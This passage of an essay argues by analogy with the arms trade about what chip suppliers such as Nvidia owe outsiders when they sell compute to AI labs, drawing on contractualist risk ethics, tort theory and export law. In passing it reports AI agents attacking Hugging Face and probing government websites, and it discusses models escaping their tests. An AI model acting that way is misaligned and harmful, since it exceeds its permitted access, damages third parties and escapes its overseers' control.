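States also buy AI for military purposes. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell into a bitter dispute over their $200 million contract when the company refused to allow unrestricted use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Defense Secretary designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, and a judge blocked the designation in March. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful purpose" wording and negotiated similar limits into its contract, although critics doubt that those limits are firm. Barry cites both companies as sellers that at least name the uses that worry them.

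Military use, like buying rifles, isn't wrong in itself. But a government that used a model for unlawful surveillance would be a principal in the ordinary sense, and a compute supplier that knew about it would be helping. The supplier can also learn a lot in advance, because the dispute has made the buyer's demands and the labs' limits public. These limits partly serve as an end-use statement, with the lab, not the compute supplier, asking its customer for the undertaking.

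### Judging the two sales

An arms-trade norm based on the buyer's wrongful intentions rules out little in the domestic sale. The private lab intends no wrong, and the supplier would learn almost nothing from its sincere promise to use the chips for lawful research. A lab with secure test systems and a lab with faulty ones could sign the same promise, yet the supplier's responsibility would be quite different. The supplier has to ask how the lab trains and tests its models, and whether it has repaired earlier failures. A supplier that knowingly equips a reckless lab shares in its recklessness, whether or not we call this complicity. If the lab is careful, the supplier still contributes directly to the risk, and the sale is permissible only if that risk is justified. The arms-trade norm still applies to the lab's customers, including military ones, and there the supplier's main concern should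 be whether the lab polices them.

The export sale is much closer to an arms deal. A state-linked buyer may want the chips for surveillance, hacking or weapons design, and if its government has a record of such abuses, the supplier can't claim ignorance. The comparison holds even though chips are not weapons, because a buyer can deliberately put a harmless product to dangerous use. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union eight milling machines that were harmless in themselves but could make much quieter submarine propellers. Barry cites congressional estimates that the US Navy would need up to $30 billion to regain its advantage.

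Even so, investigating the foreign buyer's intentions would reveal only part of the danger. The buyer's engineers can misconfigure a test as easily as Anthropic's did, and a supplier in a rival country would probably be among the last to hear of it.

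## Second check: who bears the risk, and does it matter that the seller does too?

Critics of the arms comparison often say that weapons kill identifiable third parties while frontier AI endangers everyone. For example, a violent police force uses rifles on the people it wants to hurt, whereas a misconfigured AI test can hurt anybody whose computers the model happens to reach, and a much worse accident might also hurt the people who sold the chips. This argument combines three claims: that we can identify the victims of weapons, that weapons do their harm in one place, and that an arms seller is safe from its own goods while a compute supplier isn't. The first two are mostly wrong. The third is partly right, but less follows from it than a supplier might hope.

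### Identified and statistical victims

People do care more about victims they can identify. *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012) describes the case of Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations. People will often give more to rescue one child like her than to save a larger number of statistical victims, known only as a figure in a forecast. The article counts a victim as identified even if we don't know their name, as with someone lying injured in a particular wrecked car.

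Most victims of arms sales don't meet even that standard at the time of the sale. A protester whom the police will shoot in three years may not have joined a protest yet. The rifle maker knows only which group the victims will come from, such as dissidents or a minority, and how the regime has treated that group so far.

Contractualists disagree about whether this difference affects the duty. They follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. They compare the strongest complaints that individuals could raise, and do not let many small complaints add up to outweigh a large one. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, works through a series of cases, most of which come from Michael Otsuka. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States. The government can stop it in one of two ways: Bob Johnson of Florida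 loses a leg, or forty million Californians are put in danger. The cases differ only in how the danger falls on the Californians. The sales in the last column are added here for comparison.

| Case | What happens in California | Nearest sale |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | Exactly one person dies, because of a genetic predisposition that she already has | Rifles for police who hold a list of people to kill |
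| Wheel | Exactly one person dies, and a giant roulette wheel picks the victim | Rifles for police who will shoot somebody at the next protest |
| Guns | A separate random device threatens each person, and there is a 63% chance that at least one dies | Land mines scattered around villages |
| Gas | There is a 1 in 40 million chance that a gas turns toxic and kills everyone | Chips that add a tiny chance of a worldwide catastrophe |

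In every case the expected number of deaths is one, and as far as the government can tell, each Californian's risk is 1 in 40 million. But Steuwer treats Dust differently. The person with the predisposition is doomed from the start, so she can object to certain death even though nobody knows who she is, and her complaint outweighs the loss of Bob's leg. In Wheel nobody is doomed beforehand, so each Californian has only a tiny complaint, and Steuwer would let the government spare the leg. Otsuka's intuition is that Bob should lose his leg in Wheel too.

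On Steuwer's view, then, what matters is how large a risk each person runs, given how things already stand, and not whether anyone knows the victim's name. This makes better sense of the arms trade than identifiability does. A dissident in a police state may run a risk of one in a hundred, which gives her a strong complaint against the rifle maker even if nobody has put her on a list. One sale of chips may impose a risk on her that is thousands of times smaller. If AI suppliers owe outsiders less than arms suppliers do, it is because the risk to each person is small, and that reason no longer holds if the risk turns out to be large.

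Another defence of favouring identified victims supports protecting the people whom AI endangers. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) imagines that you must either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person in front of you, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. Zameska argues that you must destroy the box, because the person facing the gun certainly exists and you owe her a justification, whereas there may be nobody in the box to owe one to. By this standard, everyone now alive is in the position of the person facing the gun, because we know that they all exist and that a total catastrophe would make all of them victims. Someone who treads on a land mine in thirty years may not have been born when the manufacturer sold it, so the arms trade's rules already protect people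 whose existence is less certain than that of AI's potential victims.

A serious problem for Zameska's argument is that it seems to imply you should still destroy the box if it has a one-in-six chance of containing a hundred people. Zameska replies that contractualists have this kind of trouble with numbers anyway, which is true but doesn't count in the argument's favor. Still, nobody in this debate thinks that an unidentified victim has no claim at all. Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, starts from wrongs done to a particular person, such as feeding you contaminated meat. A supplier that puts everyone at unjustified risk wrongs particular people too, even if it can't pick out a group.

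### Weapons that already harm indiscriminately

The claim that weapons do their harm in one place is fairly accurate for rifles but false for land mines and nerve gas, which Christensen used to show that some weapons may not be sold to anyone. Christensen adds depleted uranium shells as a possible third case. British and American forces fired them in Iraq and the Balkans, and they release radioactive particles that may cause cancer, last for decades and travel far from the point of impact.

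Nuclear weapons are a stronger counterexample because selling them puts the seller at risk too. Fallout crosses borders, and a large nuclear war could ruin the country that supplied the weapons along with the ones that fired them, yet nobody treats that shared risk as a reason to worry less about selling warheads.

Diffuse harm changes what kind of rule makes sense. A government can ask whether a particular police force deserves rifles, but no buyer deserves nerve gas, so the rule for nerve gas has to be about the goods rather than the buyer. Christensen says the main question about such weapons is whether anyone may ever use them, and so whether anyone should make them. That question makes little sense for AI chips, since most of their uses endanger nobody, but it makes more sense for particular uses, such as testing a model's hacking skill on a system from which it can escape. If nobody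 may run such a test, a buyer's good character does not excuse running one.

The contrast between Guns and Gas shows one way in which the spread of harm really is different. Land mines kill a few people at a time, year after year, and aid workers can count the dead. A tiny chance of a worldwide catastrophe causes no deaths unless the catastrophe happens, so a supplier can learn almost nothing from its clean record. Suppose it has made 1,000 sales without a disaster and believes that each carried a risk of one in a million. If the true risk had been a hundred times greater, or 1 in 10,000 per sale, the record would still be clean about 90% of the time. Arms exporters can look at what a buyer did with the last shipment, but a compute supplier has to look at smaller failures, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, and judge whether they could have been larger.

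### Does sharing a danger make it fair?

A compute supplier can't excuse the risk it creates by saying that it runs the risk too, if the legal theorist George Fletcher is right about when that excuse works. People do tend to forgive a danger more readily when the person who created it was also exposed to it.

Fletcher (1972) argues in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* that victims have a right to compensation for injuries from nonreciprocal risks, meaning risks greater in degree and different in order from those the victims impose in return. Reciprocal risks are those that people impose on one another in roughly equal measure, and each person must bear them without compensation. Two aeroplanes in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so neither pilot can claim for a collision unless the other was negligent. A pilot who flies over a house endangers the people inside, who do nothing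 to endanger him, so he or the aeroplane's owner must pay for any damage on the ground, however carefully he flew.

If the aeroplane falls on the house, the pilot will probably die along with the family, and he may have been in more danger than they were. This doesn't change Fletcher's verdict, because reciprocity depends on whether the family endangers the pilot, and they don't endanger him just because he shares their danger. A compute supplier is in the pilot's position. Its staff would suffer from a worldwide catastrophe like everybody else, but a farmer in Peru has done nothing to expose them to one.

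Whether a risk is reciprocal also depends on whom one compares. Fletcher discusses an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which a landowner's new reservoir burst into an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the mine owner won. Fletcher thinks the mine owner would have lost in textile country, where everyone had mills, dams and reservoirs, because neighbours there exposed one another to floods. The frontier labs and their suppliers are like those mill owners. Each adds to the danger that the others face, so Google has a weak complaint against Nvidia for enabling OpenAI. But nearly everyone else is like the mine owner, exposed to a risk without imposing a similar one in return.

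Ordinary people also contribute to the risk by paying for chatbots and owning Nvidia shares through their pensions, but Fletcher's treatment of animals suggests that this is a weak defense for a supplier. We all put up with one another's dogs, whereas someone who keeps a wild animal is liable for whatever it does. An order for 100,000 advanced chips contributes far more to the risk than a chatbot subscription, which is comparable to keeping a dog, and many of the people at risk don't even have a subscription.

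Fletcher bases all this on a principle of equal security, which entitles each of us to as much safety as is compatible with the same safety for everyone else. In his view, the neighbours can't forbid an activity just because it violates this principle, since society may need reservoirs and aeroplanes, but those who run the activity must pay the people they injure. He calls this payment a "surrogate" for the security the injured people lost.

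Compensation works well for accidents of the size seen so far. A lab whose agents break into a company's systems can pay for the repairs, and a supplier that contributed to the accident can pay a share. It cannot work for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as a necessary part of what permits us to run risks at other people's expense. If they are right, a supplier cannot defend a risk of extinction the way an airline defends flying over houses, and needs a justification that holds before the accident.

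Fletcher also excuses people who couldn't have known of the danger. In a Utah case, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young, and the court rejected the farmer's claim because nobody would have expected that reaction. After the summer of 2026, a compute supplier can't claim that kind of ignorance about escapes.

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral rationale for the reciprocity test and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and how the benefits of the risky activity are distributed. If Slavny is right, the supplier would avoid Fletcher's argument but face a similar one. The supplier can refuse an order or attach conditions to it, while the farmer in Peru can do nothing to avoid the risk. The benefits are less one-sided,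 because a frontier model may one day help to find a drug that she needs. That is a much better argument for selling chips than the seller's own exposure to the risk. But the profit goes to the supplier and the lab, and it is much more certain than the drug.

The supplier's exposure might still matter if it came with consent. An engineer at a chip company has chosen to work there, knows more than most people about what the chips can do, and earns a good salary. She has accepted the risk about as clearly as anyone could, though she would still face it if she resigned. Outsiders have no choice of this kind. Citizens of the supplier's country can at least vote for a government that regulates it. If that country is the United States, they make up about 4% of the world's population, and the other 96% have no say. Requiring everyone's consent before anything risky may happen would be absurd, since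 that would forbid aeroplanes as well. But without that consent, the supplier can't cite its own willingness to run the risk as a reason why others should run it.

### Why self-interest is a weak safeguard

Sharing a danger might make the seller careful, even if it doesn't make the danger fair. How careful depends on the seller's share of the danger, and a calculation with invented numbers illustrates how small that share is.

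Suppose a sale adds a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that kills all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 8,000. If the supplier has 40,000 staff, 0.04 of those expected deaths are among them. Including their families might raise this to 0.16. A company that cared only about its staff would therefore count only one in 200,000 of the expected deaths.

Suppose the sale would bring in $1 billion of profit, and the company would give up $10 million to prevent one expected death among the people it cares about. If it cares only about its staff, the risk costs it $400,000, and it makes the sale. If it cares about everyone equally, the risk costs $80 billion, and it refuses. The selfish company would refuse only if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 400, while the impartial one would refuse if it were above 1 in 80 million. At any risk between those figures, a company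 can look after its own people and still make a sale it ought to refuse.

Some philosophers would reject the figure of 8,000 because it adds up tiny risks to different people. Scanlon imagines Jones, a worker who is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Most of us think no amount of annoyance among the viewers could justify leaving him there. Steuwer argues that if we may not add up their annoyances, we may not add up the tiny risks in Gas either, so the government may release the gas to save Bob's leg. By the same reasoning, the supplier faces 8 billion small complaints, which may not be added up and treated as the equivalent of 8,000 deaths.

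This is a serious objection to the calculation, but it doesn't make self-interest a safeguard, since the supplier's employees have small complaints too. It also applies less cleanly to an industry than to a comet, because the government in Gas acts once, whereas suppliers keep selling. A thousand such sales would expose every person alive to a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and few people would call that trivial. Much also depends on what people would lose if the risk weren't taken. Bob would lose a leg. If the supplier turns down an order, its shareholders lose some money, although a sick person who would have benefited from the lab's work might lose much more.

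Including future generations would make the sum vastly bigger, but Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that appeals to the far future conflict with plausible doubts about adding up small claims in this way. The case against relying on the seller's self-interest doesn't depend on including future generations.

A supplier could fairly reply that directors don't weigh risks in hundredths of a death. An arms company's directors lose nothing when its customers fight a war abroad, and a long war brings more orders. A worldwide catastrophe, however, would kill the compute supplier's directors and their children and leave its owners with nothing. They could not protect themselves by buying insurance or moving somewhere safer. People often go to great lengths to avoid total ruin, even when it is very unlikely, and a manager who would accept a small chance of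 losing a factory might well refuse the same chance of losing everything. Arms suppliers face no comparable risk from what they sell, except perhaps in the case of nuclear weapons.

The reply is right about the motive, but fear of ruin can only restrain managers who believe ruin is possible, and Huang called the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "lunacy". A company that makes its money from chip sales also has a strong reason to find the sceptics persuasive. Even a director who believes there is a one-in-a-million risk may accept it for a share of the profit, just as people accept a small risk of death to drive to the coast.

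Fear of ruin also applies only to the worst case. A model could shut down hospitals on another continent, or help a dictator watch his citizens, without worrying anyone at the supplier. Sellers have even ignored dangers to their own countries. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg evidently weren't deterred by that risk when they sold the Soviet Union the milling machines for quieter submarines. Japan and Norway both relied on the American navy for protection, so the sale helped to weaken their defences.

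Nvidia has recently taken on a more ordinary kind of risk. In September 2026, it announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, for $12,930,300,000. The parties expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face already ran its paid hosting on Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2026). Once the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the victim of an accident at one of its best-known customers, and would itself bear the cost of another such attack.

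The purchase shouldn't be read as Nvidia taking responsibility for the risks it helps to create. Huang's announcement doesn't mention the attack. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company approached Nvidia because it needed more resources and scale, and that he blamed the breach on Hugging Face's own engineering mistakes. Owning Hugging Face does give Nvidia a reason to care about such attacks. But the cheapest response is to improve Hugging Face's defences, which Huang's talk of strengthening its infrastructure suggests he may do anyway. That would protect Nvidia's property and the 200,000 companies that use the platform, but not the next company that a lab's agents find. That company's safety would still depend on somebody asking the lab how it contains its models.

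### Which norms need a victim one can name

Several arms-trade norms depend on whom the buyer is likely to hurt. A licensing officer who must refuse a sale where serious abuse is foreseeable looks at what the buyer has done to dissidents, minorities or neighbouring countries. If the danger is an accident that could hurt anyone, there is no such group to look at, and the officer may approve a sale to a reckless lab because it has never oppressed anybody. The reason for the norm still applies, but the officer needs evidence about how the buyer operates.

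The end-use statement is weakened more, because its most valuable promises protect particular people, as when a police force promises not to use its rifles against demonstrators. A lab's promise not to harm anyone gives the supplier nothing to check. After delivery, an inspector can count chips in a data centre without knowing who is at risk from them, but must know who the potential victims are to look for signs of abuse.

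The case for government authorisation remains as strong when the seller shares the risk, because the calculation above shows that the seller still has little reason to weigh the danger to outsiders. If anything, the norm needs to go further, since a government also answers to only a fraction of the people exposed. Public reporting becomes more important, because everyone at risk has an interest in knowing about large sales. States will also find it harder to justify the exceptions for commercial secrets.

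Controls on diversion don't depend on identifying a victim, because a careful buyer can resell its chips to a careless one no matter who an accident would harm. Bans on whole types of weapon, such as land mines, have never required an identifiable victim either. If such a ban is wrong for AI chips, the reason is their many harmless uses, not the lack of an identifiable victim.

### The domestic and export sales compared

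In the domestic sale, the victims of the lab's most serious accident can't be identified in advance. That doesn't reduce what the supplier owes them, unless the risk to each person would stay small across all the sales that suppliers are likely to make. The supplier's own exposure doesn't reduce it either, because its staff accepted the danger for a salary, while most people in other countries have neither accepted it nor been paid. The supplier's willingness to sell is therefore poor evidence that the sale is safe, and someone who considers the risk to outsiders needs to check the sale.

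The export sale also endangers identifiable groups. If the state-linked buyer uses the chips to track dissidents, the dissidents are the victims, the supplier's staff are safe, and every arms-trade norm applies as it would to rifles. If the buyer uses them for military hacking, the likely targets include the supplier's own country. The supplier then has more to fear than in the domestic sale, though the milling-machine case suggests that it shouldn't be trusted to act on that fear.

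A runaway model would threaten the same 8 billion people whether the accident happened in the rival country or at home. A supplier that refuses to export chips for fear of accidents, but sells the same chips to a domestic lab, needs some evidence that the domestic lab is more careful.

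## Third check: who the buyer is and which government stands behind the sale

Compute goes mostly to private companies at home. The biggest arms makers also sell mostly at home, but to the state. People who reject the arms comparison often say that weapons go to foreign governments while compute goes to private companies at home, which is wrong about those arms makers.

### Who buys Nvidia's chips

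Nvidia sorts its revenue by where its direct customers have their headquarters. Nvidia (2026) reported these figures for the quarter to 26 July:

| Customer's headquarters | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $60.1 billion | 62% |
| Taiwan | $27.0 billion | 28% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $7.9 billion | 8% |
| Elsewhere | $1.3 billion | 1% |

The American share is probably understated, because many direct customers build servers for others. In *Segment Information*, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe. If that share held for all the Taiwanese revenue in the July quarter, American customers and these end customers together accounted for about 84% of sales. This figure is rough and includes European customers.

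A few buyers account for much of Nvidia's revenue. In the following quarter, which ended on 25 October, three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of it, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). These customers may be server builders, so they may not be the three largest users. Nvidia's split by market is more informative. Of the $115.8 billion in revenue that quarter, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud operators and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

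Nvidia mentions public sector bodies among its indirect customers but gives no separate figure for governments. The big cloud operators account for 52% of its revenue, so governments can't be the main buyers.

In its 2024 annual report, Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, attributed 73% of its sales to the US government and 26% to international customers, which leaves about 1% for American businesses and everyone else. Lockheed and Nvidia both depend on their home market, but Lockheed's dominant customer is the US government, whereas Nvidia's largest customers are a handful of companies.

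Domestic sales of arms and chips need no export licence, so the buyer's identity matters for oversight. When the Pentagon buys jets, Congress votes the money, officials write the specification, and voters can punish both if the purchase was a mistake. A lab can buy chips without approval from anyone outside the lab and its supplier.

The arms trade's rule for private domestic buyers comes from retail gun sales, where American law requires a licensed dealer to run a background check on an ordinary customer. A frontier lab buying 100,000 chips faces no equivalent check.

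In one respect, the supplier has taken the government's place in backing the buyer. Nvidia disclosed that in August 2026 it guaranteed part of an OpenAI affiliate's lease and power payments at a data-centre campus in Ohio, and that it would pay up to $105 billion if the tenant defaults in certain ways. In exchange, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. The cap exceeds Nvidia's revenue for the July quarter, though the guarantees start in phases from fiscal 2029 and end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. A seller that guarantees its customer's site payments for up to 20 years can hardly claim not to know what the customer is doing.

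### Can a lab plead self-defence?

Christensen's defence of the arms trade rests on a state's duty to protect its citizens, and a private lab has no such duty. This matters only for the dangerous part of the lab's work, where it has to justify exposing outsiders to a risk. A state can justify storing explosives near a town by saying that its army needs them, but if a company did so on its own initiative because it had read worrying things about a foreign power, the police would investigate.

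National rivalry might let the lab use the state's justification of defending its citizens. The argument would be that a hostile state is trying to build powerful AI and would threaten our citizens if it got there first, so our government must have AI at least as good. In the United States only private labs can build it, so on this argument the risks they take to stay ahead serve the nation's defence, and their chip suppliers are helping to defend the country. Amodei's case for arming democracies with AI leads in this direction, although he sets limits on it.

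Christensen makes four demands of governments that arm unpleasant regimes in the name of safety. These demands are a good test of this argument, since it also justifies endangering some people to protect others.

The gain in safety has to be real. A lead in AI may well deter a rival, or help to repair software before foreign hackers exploit it. But haste also endangers the country that the plea is supposed to protect. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. Nobody knows whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

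Citizens also need a claim to the extra safety. They plausibly have a claim to protection from a foreign power that could disable their hospitals, but it's much less clear that they have one to a two-year lead rather than a one-year lead. People who argue from rivalry seldom say how much of a lead would be enough.

The plea also requires that there be no acceptable alternative, which is hard to show when chips are being exported. If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, refusing to sell it chips widens the lead without adding any danger at home. A supplier that sells to both sides is in an especially awkward position, because it can't justify risky domestic training by the need to stay ahead of China while also helping China advance faster.

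Lastly, the means must be permissible. Most of the people who would suffer from a runaway model live in neither country. A government may put its own citizens at some risk in their common defence, because they share the benefit and can vote it out. It needs a different argument for putting people in other countries, such as Peru, at risk, and fear of China isn't obviously a sufficient one.

The plea could hold if a government examined the evidence and concluded that a particular project was necessary for defence. But the government would have to make that judgement itself and commission, pay for or order the work, because a lab can't make itself part of the armed forces. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far a lab and the armed forces can disagree.

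A lab that did get the government's backing would also face restrictions. A lab that justifies its work as national defence is an arms maker, at least for that work, so it can't reject the restrictions on arms makers as irrelevant to a software company. The compute supplier would get the same backing and face the same restrictions.

### The case for selling to a rival

American officials who favour chip sales to China argue that the sales are good for America, not that China needs the chips for its defence. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, thought it better to have Chinese AI running on American chips, which preserves American leverage, than to give China a reason to build its own. The sales also earn money for American chipmakers and, through a 25% tariff, for the Treasury.

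Revenue is a weak reason to make the sale. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, which CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* put at about 2% of the company's revenue. Losing those sales would disappoint shareholders but wouldn't endanger anyone. If a buyer's government tortures people, that revenue doesn't justify helping it.

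The argument from leverage is more serious. It resembles the claim, which Christensen rejects, that arms sales give the supplier influence over a regime. Such influence requires the buyer to depend on the seller and to believe that the seller might stop selling. The second condition holds, since in 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, allowed them again a few months later, and then approved the far more powerful H200.

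Those reversals also gave China a reason to avoid dependence. Khawam recounts that Beijing told its companies not to buy H20s and, when the H200 became available, told the big technology firms to pause their orders. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media, "The purpose of importing is to catch up better". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reads Beijing's reluctance as a negotiating tactic. He may be right, but a buyer that is able to bargain like this isn't under anyone's control.

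The leverage also seems to serve a different purpose from the one Christensen has in mind. Christensen is concerned with influence over how a regime treats people, whereas this leverage is supposed to keep America ahead in the technology business. Nobody in this debate has promised that Chinese surveillance will become less harsh because it runs on Nvidia's chips. Keeping America ahead may be a sound reason of national interest, but it doesn't answer a dissident's complaint that an American company helped the police find her.

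### The bill to review chip exports like arms sales

The existing licence system for chips differs from the one for weapons. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered H200 exports to China case by case, where it previously presumed that it would refuse. Khawam and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describe the main conditions:

- exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
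- shipments may not exceed 50% of the number of those chips sold in the United States;
- the exporter must certify that its Chinese customers screen their own users, to keep the chips from the military;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave;
- a 25% tariff applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

The first two conditions and the tariff protect American buyers and the Treasury, while certification and testing serve national security. None of the five concerns how the buyer treats its own citizens, which is one of the main things the Arms Trade Treaty requires an exporter to assess. A licence under this rule therefore shows that officials think a sale is compatible with American interests, but it is poor evidence that the sale wrongs nobody.

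Even the security conditions may be weak. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, who found that officials would struggle to verify the certifications because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. The cap would have allowed nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice as many as Khawam says Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

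Few of the chips seem to have arrived. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter mainland China. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, and gave no reason. A day earlier, the Commerce Department had issued rules on overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*.

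Many members of Congress thought the January rule too permissive and looked to arms law for a remedy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI OVERWATCH Act on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored the Senate version, S. 4456. According to Khawam, the committee's text would require the Commerce Department to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving an export of chips like the H200 to China, Russia, Iran or another country of concern. Congress could then block the sale by joint resolution.

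The bill takes this procedure from the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed major American weapons sales since 1976. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, but none has ultimately blocked a sale, because the president can veto the resolution and Congress then needs two thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

Khawam argues that the useful scrutiny happens earlier. By custom, the State Department shows Congress a proposed arms sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and look into the end users. If a senior member of a relevant committee places a "hold", the department generally waits until it has resolved the member's concern. The formal notice also makes the sale public, so journalists and campaigners can object. Officials also judge a foreign chip sale when they review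 an ordinary licence, but they may do so in private, whereas the bill would make their judgement public.

For the most powerful chips, such as Nvidia's top Blackwell models, the committee's text went beyond the arms-sale procedure. It required the Commerce Department to refuse every application to export them to a country of concern, with no waivers, and it cancelled existing licences. Chipmakers had designed products to fall just under the legal limits, so the text applied a stricter limit to any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026.

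Under another provision, approved American cloud companies could deploy chips in most other countries without some of the usual licences, as long as the companies kept ownership and control of the chips. This follows the distinction between rifles and jets, since a supplier can recall jets but not rifles.

By the start of December the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate had already added it and two related measures to its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* then reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to keep all three in the final text, which both chambers still had to pass. The version she describes would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months.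 It would also restrict Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, so it would cover who uses the chips as well as where they are shipped.

Opponents have a good historical example from 1998, when Congress reclassified commercial communications satellites as munitions after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the change says he regrets it. He writes that foreign manufacturers built a supply chain without American parts and advertised their satellites as free of American arms rules, and he expects chip buyers to do the same.

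His example is a good warning against treating a commercial product as a weapon. But American parts became a nuisance to ordinary customers because Congress put satellites under the same export rules as missiles, whatever their destination. The AI OVERWATCH Act leaves chips with the Commerce Department, focuses on a short list of countries and makes some exports to others easier. It adopts the arms trade's concern with particular recipients but little else. A French buyer would have much less reason to avoid American chips than a French satellite company had to avoid American parts in 1999.

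### Victims abroad after *Cisco v. Doe*

A government can refuse a licence on behalf of its own citizens. People harmed by a foreign buyer have no say in that decision, so for years some of them tried to hold suppliers responsible in American courts.

The most relevant case concerned computing equipment. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sued the American networking company Cisco in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had designed and customised parts of the Golden Shield, a Chinese surveillance system, and that the authorities used it to find believers, whom they detained and tortured. Cisco denied wrongdoing. If the allegations were true, Cisco would resemble the database consultants described as co-principals in the summary of Lepora and Goodin's book.

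The plaintiffs relied on two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law, and the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets victims sue individuals who torture under a foreign state's authority. The Supreme Court took the case, *Cisco v. Doe*, to decide whether these laws also allow suits against those who aid and abet the abuse. Its June 2026 decision barred such claims against suppliers.

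The consequences are worst for victims of a licensed sale. A supplier that smuggles chips can still face prosecution for breaking export law. A supplier that keeps to the terms of its licence has broken no export rule, and a dissident whom the buyer tracks down can no longer use the old statutes to argue that the supplier helped the buyer.

The Court was interpreting statutes, so its decision doesn't make such a supplier innocent. A company that knowingly helps to persecute people is complicit whether or not they can sue it. But in practice the supplier's own refusal now matters more, because fewer legal checks remain if it chooses badly.

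### What reaches a sale at home

The export rules don't apply when a supplier sells to a lab in its own country. California's legislature came closest to regulating such sales in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section would have put duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster.

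The section defined such a cluster by its network speed and by a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of the time, performs about 10^15, so the threshold was roughly 100,000 of them. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
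- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the check if it came back for more;
- keep records of access for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

Other know-your-customer proposals include similar identity checks. The shutdown duty is less common. It suits compute better than anything in the Arms Trade Treaty does, because a cloud company can stop a training run that has gone wrong.

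Yet SB 1047 would not have covered the domestic sale. Its customer checks applied to anyone who operated a computing cluster for a customer, so Amazon would have had to check a lab that rented 100,000 chips from it. If a supplier sold the same chips to the lab outright, the supplier would not be operating a cluster, and the lab, using the chips in its own building, would have no customer to check.

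Later laws impose duties on model developers. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models also regulate developers. Google has duties under such laws because it trains frontier models, and would have none if it only rented out its chips.

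The laws still help a supplier that wants to behave well, though no regulator will penalise a supplier for failing to look into a lab's safety practices. The supplier can read what the lab has promised about testing and containment, and ask about any incident that becomes public. After that, it can't reasonably say that the lab's safety practices were none of its business and impossible to find out.

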